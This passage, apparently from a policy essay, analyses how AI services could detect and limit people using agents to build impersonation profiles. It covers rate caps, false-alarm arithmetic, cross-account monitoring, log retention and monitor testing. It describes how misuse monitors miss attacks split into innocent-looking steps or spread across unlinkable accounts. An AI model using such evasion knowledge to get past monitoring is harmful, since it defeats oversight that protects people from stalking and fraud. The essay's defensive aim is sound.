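The accounting is still useful without the guarantee. *PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets a cloud-hosted model plan work on a user's private files without reading them. The system gives each object in those files a disclosure budget that covers the whole series of exchanges. In tests on 60 tasks, the model received none of the sensitive items, and the full system reduced usefulness by less than 2.2%. Yu and colleagues measure exposure by the most exposed object, because revealing too much about a single object may be enough to identify it.

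A service could also keep a record for each subject, listing the parts of the person's life that its answers have connected and any samples of voice, face or writing it has supplied. The agent could then check whether a new answer, added to earlier ones, would complete something that the rule forbids in a single task.

### What a daily cap can do

Throttling limits how many profiles, or how much of one, a requester can get in a given time. Chen and colleagues' fastest accurate agent took 315 seconds per profile, so one copy running all day could complete about 274. A cap of five profiles a day per account would cut that by about 98%, and running more copies of the agent on the same account wouldn't help.

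| Requester's target | Profiles needed | One process, no cap | Cap of five a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya alone | 1 | About 5 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| Every member of her club | 200 | 17.5 hours | 40 days |
| The university employees in the German phishing study with public information | 4,010 | 15 days | 802 days |

The cap would therefore hinder an impostor who wants to profile the whole club, but not one who has already chosen Maya. It would do very little against a stalker, who usually has one target. It also wouldn't have affected the researchers in the German study, who ran their own models.

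Some honest people need many profiles. Under a cap of five a day, a reporter with a leaked list of 300 company directors would need 60 days. The cap should exclude facts about public roles, so that she could research the directors' business dealings without waiting. It should also count the people researched, not the questions asked, so that a tenant with ten questions about one landlord uses only one of his five. A screening company could get a higher limit after proving its identity and agreeing to regular checks.

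Limiting how much a requester learns about one subject is harder, because the most useful facts may come first. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) measured how much protected information had leaked between cooperating agents at five points in their exchange. Of 311 first-time disclosures, 188 occurred between the first and second points, and later turns added little. Those leaks came from private data, not web research, but they suggest that a limit starting after ten questions would often come too late. A service would do better to slow down when an answer connects another part of the subject's life, even if the requester has asked few questions.

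### Why most alarms would be false

Malicious requests are probably rare, and better accuracy only partly solves the problem this creates for a detector. As an invented example, suppose a service handles 10 million lookups of people a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious lookups and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Most people would call such a detector good.

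| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious lookups | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless lookups | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |

Only 900 of the 100,890 flags, or about 0.9%, are correct. If the service banned everyone it flagged, it would ban 111 honest people for each malicious one. If staff spent five minutes on each flag, the service would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless lookup in 11,000.

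A second, equally accurate check would help if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. It would leave 810 malicious lookups and about 1,000 harmless ones flagged, so 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the two checks would probably make many of the same mistakes, because a reporter investigating an official's family would look suspicious for the same reasons both times.

Long tasks also create false alarms, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes for harmless sessions of up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models process). If an agent opens 50 pages and a detector has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each, about 40% of harmless tasks will set it off. A developer therefore has to set the false-alarm rate for the whole task rather than for each page.

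A flag is thus a good reason for the agent to ask what the facts are for, but not a good reason for a ban. Answering takes an honest requester perhaps half a minute. A malicious one can lie, but under the model rule that won't get him Maya's address. The service could close accounts only on stronger evidence, such as a stated intention to frighten her.

The service can also look for patterns across accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) used simulated cyberattacks to test a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar error rate. At 100 to one, the grouping monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, and both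 wrongly refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and in the invented example above, harmless lookups outnumber malicious ones by 10,000 to one.

A determined requester can also spread questions over accounts or companies that no single service can connect. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies under that condition. Each policy could block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same kinds of help and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. No policy stopped the attacks within those limits. Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs something extra, such as reliable proof of identity or a cost for opening new accounts, but note that stronger identity checks reduce access and privacy.

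Requests about one person may be easier to connect than the computing tasks in these studies, because they share a subject. If two accounts ask about Maya in one week, the service can notice the overlap without knowing who owns the accounts. But one may belong to a parent at the club and the other to a prospective employer, and blocking both would refuse each person because of what the other asked.

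### The cost of a log

A record of who asked about whom could harm people even if nobody misused an agent. It might show that a reporter is investigating a minister, that an employee is looking into her manager, or that a woman has searched for the man she is hiding from. A hacker could steal it, and a court could order the company to hand it over. In *Chatrie*, police could search Google's Location History only because Google had kept it.

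The developer can reduce this risk by keeping less data, but each cut in data also limits what the service can detect. The periods in the table are examples.

| What the service keeps | What it could notice | What a leak would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the task ends | A kit assembled within one task | Nothing about past requests |
| Number of private subjects per account, for a day | Bulk profiling | Which accounts look up many people |
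| Number of accounts asking about each subject, for a week | Sudden interest in one person | Who has attracted attention |
| Kinds of fact each account received about each subject, for 30 days | A kit built over several sessions | Who asked about whom |

A daily cap needs only the second row, plus a way to recognise a subject the requester has already asked about. Instead of the subject's name, the service could store a code computed from their identity with a secret key. This would protect people if the log leaked without the key. Anyone with both could compute Maya's code and search the log for it, so the service should store the log and key separately and replace the key often.

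Counts of requests about each subject reveal less about requesters, but they are hard to interpret. Forty accounts might ask about Maya in a day because people are harassing her, or because she has just won a national title. The service could withhold more information about her for a few days, which would protect her in the first case and do little harm in the second.

Keeping records for only 30 days lets an impostor wait until day 31 and start again with a clean account, when lasting facts such as the name of Maya's sister will still be accurate. Short retention still catches people in a hurry, including someone who wants facts about next weekend's meet. Thirty days of limited records would therefore be a reasonable compromise for private subjects, unlike a year of full transcripts.

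The developer also has to control who reads the log. *Auditing without Leaks Despite Curiosity* (2025) describes shared storage in which auditors can trace every effective read, but other users can't learn what anyone else has read. A service could use the same principle to record which employees open its log, though this wouldn't protect requesters from a dishonest auditor.

None of these records would show what a requester did on another company's service. Companies could combine their logs, but that would create a central register of who is researching whom. This would be more dangerous than keeping the logs separate, especially since the register still wouldn't include people who use brokers or run their own models.

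### How a developer could test the policy

Chen and colleagues proposed but did not test rate limits and filters for repeated profiling, so a developer would have to measure their effects on its own service. The developer could recruit volunteers as subjects, or invent people and publish pages about them on a closed test site. It would then write pairs of harmful and harmless requests that seek some of the same facts. For example, one tester might collect material to imitate a treasurer while another checks her qualifications for a job.

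*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) has a useful design for testing monitors. Its roughly 6,200 transcripts include harmful tasks, harmless counterparts, and versions in which the agent refuses the harmful request. The refusals test whether a monitor responds to the agent's actions or only to alarming words. Pramod and colleagues also compare monitors at a fixed false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every harmful task.

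Their results show why timing needs a separate measure. For harmful tasks split into innocent-looking steps, their best type of monitor scored a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one about 95% of the time. But every monitor was poor at raising its first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task, and a flag raised after the agent has disclosed Maya's address can't undo the disclosure.

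The main measure of success should be the share of test campaigns that end with a complete impersonation kit, because a requester needs to succeed only once. In *Monitoring Activations*, a monitor cut the estimated share of attacks that succeeded unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%. But at least one attack still succeeded unnoticed for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, down from 77 without the monitor. The developer should also give testers an ordinary search engine and the same amount of time, because the policy protects nobody if they can complete just as many kits that way.

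Wrongful refusals need equal attention. Sun and colleagues measured them on harmless requests for the same pieces of help that an attacker would want, which is a much harder test than random traffic. For profiles, such requests would come from tenants, reporters and people checking their own exposure. The developer should count unnecessary questions and delays as well as refusals, and report them separately for people with common names, whom the service is more likely to mistake for someone else.

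To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one harmless lookup in 11,000, the developer would need to test about 33,000 harmless lookups without a false alarm. A few hundred well-chosen pairs can show how a policy fails, but they are too few to establish a rate that low.

An outside auditor should repeat the tests with requests that the developer hasn't seen, because a developer can tune its policy to a familiar set. The auditor could do most of this work with test accounts and published totals, without reading real users' questions about other people. It should also check that the service deletes its records on schedule, which neither the requesters nor the people they ask about can verify.
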